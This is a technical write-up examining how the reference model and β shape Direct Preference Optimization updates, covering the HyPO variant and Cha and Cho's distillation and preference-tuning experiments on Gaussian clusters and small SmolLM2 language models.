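For DPO, Cha and Cho claim that a pair gets almost no update if the reference gives the preferred answer a tiny probability. Their argument assumes that the policy already finds the two answers about equally probable while the reference does not. That assumption fails at the start of ordinary DPO, when the policy and the reference are the same model. The difference between their log-odds is then zero, so the weight on the pair's gradient is 0.5, as for any other pair. The rest of the gradient isn't small either. When a network chooses among fixed options, the derivative of an option's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is one minus its probability, which is close to its maximum for a rare option.

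The weight does fall later, and how soon depends on β. Suppose the preferred answer starts 40 nats behind the rejected one.

| β | Weight at the start | Weight once both answers are equally probable | Log-odds of the preferred answer when the weight reaches 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Below 10^−12 | −37 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −20 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.40 | +160 |

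At β = 0.7, the value Cha and Cho used for language models, updates shrink after the policy has closed only 3 nats of the 40-nat gap, while the preferred answer is still very rare. At β = 0.01, the policy could reverse the reference's ranking while updates were still strong. So Cha and Cho are right that a reference can hold back a rare preferred answer under DPO, but only if β is large enough to weaken the updates too early in training.

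*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this early weakening "premature satisfaction". In its example, β is 1, and the rejected answer's log-probability is higher than the chosen answer's by 3 nats under the reference and by 1 nat under the policy. The policy still ranks the pair wrongly, but it has improved on the reference by 2 nats, so the weight has already fallen to 0.12.

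The effect is smaller at the β values people use than in this example. For their own training runs, Yuan and colleagues chose between β values of 0.1 and 0.01, which would give the same pair weights of 0.45 and 0.495. But whole answers can differ by tens or hundreds of nats, and then the effect can matter even at a low β. Results from *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* fit this account. The Mistral SFT model gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 43.5% of validation pairs. DPO raised the share to 49.5% at β = 0.1, 60.5% at 0.01 and 70.4% at 0.005. At 0.005, however, the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 16.25 to 12.36.

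Yuan and colleagues also compared three Llama-3-8B models: the base model, an SFT checkpoint, and a model tuned further with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. The stronger models ranked fewer pairs wrongly, but even the SimPO model gave the rejected answer a higher total log-probability in about 45% of pairs. These totals were not adjusted for length. Longer answers generally have lower totals, so some of these errors may only mean that the preferred answer was longer.

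### Ignoring the reference when it is wrong

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, HyPO, changes one term of DPO. If the reference favours the preferred answer, HyPO uses Δref as usual. If it favours the rejected answer, HyPO sets Δref to zero, so the policy itself has to favour the preferred answer before the updates weaken.

With the same SFT checkpoint as the starting model and the reference, and β = 0.01, HyPO raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 55.9% to 60.4% and the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 28.8. At this β, the gain is probably partly due to stronger updates from the first step. If the reference favours the rejected answer by 50 nats, HyPO gives the pair an initial weight of 0.62 instead of 0.5.

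HyPO would also change how much of the checkpoint's narrowness a policy inherits, which the paper does not discuss. Take two equally good answers, where the reference favours the first by L nats and labelers choose each one half the time. DPO would keep the reference's odds intact. HyPO uses L when labelers pick the first answer and zero when they pick the second. Its loss is lowest when

β(L − Δ) = βΔ, which gives Δ = L/2

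where Δ is now the policy's log-odds of the first answer over the second. The log-odds halve, whatever β is. In the eight-answer example, this has the same effect as tempering the checkpoint with an exponent of 1/2, which gives 4.5 effective answers instead of 1.5. Unlike tempering, HyPO's loss acts only on the answers that labelers compared, so it would not directly make nonsense more likely.

This calculation assumes plenty of comparisons covering every pair, and training may not reach the minimum. The tests of HyPO measured win rates and benchmark accuracy, neither of which would show the effect. Sampling repeatedly from models trained with DPO and HyPO on the same data should be an easy way to check for it. Yuan and colleagues warn that if a label is wrong and the reference is right, HyPO pushes harder towards the wrong answer than DPO does.

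The best results in these comparisons came from HyPO with the SimPO-tuned model as the reference. Going back to the usual reference lowered the AlpacaEval scores by an average of 4.1 points. A version of DPO that updates its reference during training scored 31.8 in the Llama-3 base setting, against 24.3 for ordinary DPO. Both changes move the reference further along the training pipeline, away from the pretrained model, and developers who choose a reference by win rate will tend to do the same.

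### Tests with Gaussian clusters and small language models

Cha and Cho measure recall and precision with average log-probabilities, which fit closely with the quantities used for KL to base:

recall = average of log q(x) over samples from the target distribution p

precision = average of log p(x) over samples from the model q

Recall equals −KL(p || q) minus the entropy of p, so forward KL rises when recall falls. Precision is the negative cross-entropy.

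In the first experiment, the target distribution was eight clusters of points in a plane. A broad model with six Gaussian components learned from samples of the target, and a narrow model with three or four components learned from samples of the broad model. In an illustration with strong sharpening, distillation lowered recall from −2.01 to −2.96 while precision stayed at −2.27. The narrow model's forward KL from the target rose by about 1 nat, but its typical outputs were just as plausible as before, so checking the plausibility of individual outputs would not have revealed the loss of recall.

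They then rewarded the models for producing points near one chosen cluster. One pipeline applied preference tuning to the narrow model, and the other tuned the broad model before distilling it to the same small size. Before tuning, the broad model produced more than twice as many points with the highest reward as the three-component model. Over 20 random seeds, with PPO, GRPO and DPO, tuning the broad model first generally gave a higher final reward and a better match to the chosen cluster. The other pipeline did not catch up with more training. At high β, tuning the narrow model sometimes gave better overall recall, but it did so by spreading probability widely, without finding the chosen cluster.

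The second experiment used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. The target distribution was the pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter model. The broad reference was a 360-million-parameter model trained on samples from the target, and the narrow reference was a 135-million-parameter model trained on samples drawn from the broad reference at temperature 0.95. The rewards came from another 135-million-parameter model, trained on samples drawn at temperature 0.8, and were higher for text to which this model assigned higher probability. Every text began with the word "The".

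With PPO, tuning first and distilling afterwards gave better reward, recall, and precision on the rewarded text than tuning the narrow model, averaged over three seeds. With DPO, tuning first again gave better reward and precision, but slightly worse recall. Recall here measures forward KL from a pretrained model, so a narrower reference did not consistently leave the final model further from pretraining. Cha and Cho attribute the DPO result to the final distillation, which trades some recall for precision.

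PPO and DPO both eventually collapsed into repeating a few high-reward sentences, despite the penalty. Cha and Cho therefore compared earlier checkpoints. For PPO, they chose one from before the spread of rewards fell sharply, and for DPO, the one with the widest gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers. These criteria are indirect signs of diversity, because a model could write many different sentences with similar rewards, or a few sentences with very different rewards. The results describe the models only before the collapse.

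### From distillation to supervised fine-tuning

Distillation in these experiments works much like SFT, because both train a model to imitate text. SFT demonstrations also often come from other language models, as they did for the Think line of Olmo 3. Even mild sharpening adds up over a text. Suppose a text involves 100 choices between two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95 makes a text that takes the less likely word every time about 8 times rarer relative to one that always takes the more likely word.

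The sampling trap should carry over to SFT, since it depends on how rare an answer is and not on how it became rare. The results of the two pipelines are harder to transfer because, in both experiments, the narrow reference was also a smaller model and supplied the starting policy. Its poor results could come from the penalty, the starting point or the smaller model's lower capacity to learn. Lower capacity would not be a factor with SFT, which leaves the size of the network unchanged.

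The recommended change of order does not transfer either. A developer can distil a model after preference tuning, but SFT normally comes first because it teaches the model to answer at all. The nearest equivalent is to start reinforcement learning from the base model, as in Olmo 3's RL-Zero runs, which also had no KL penalty.

Isolating the effect of the reference would require training four policies of the same size, one for each combination of starting model (base or SFT) and KL reference (base or SFT). Ouyang and colleagues covered the two combinations that start from a fine-tuned checkpoint. To compare diversity, researchers would need to sample many answers per prompt from all four policies at similar quality.
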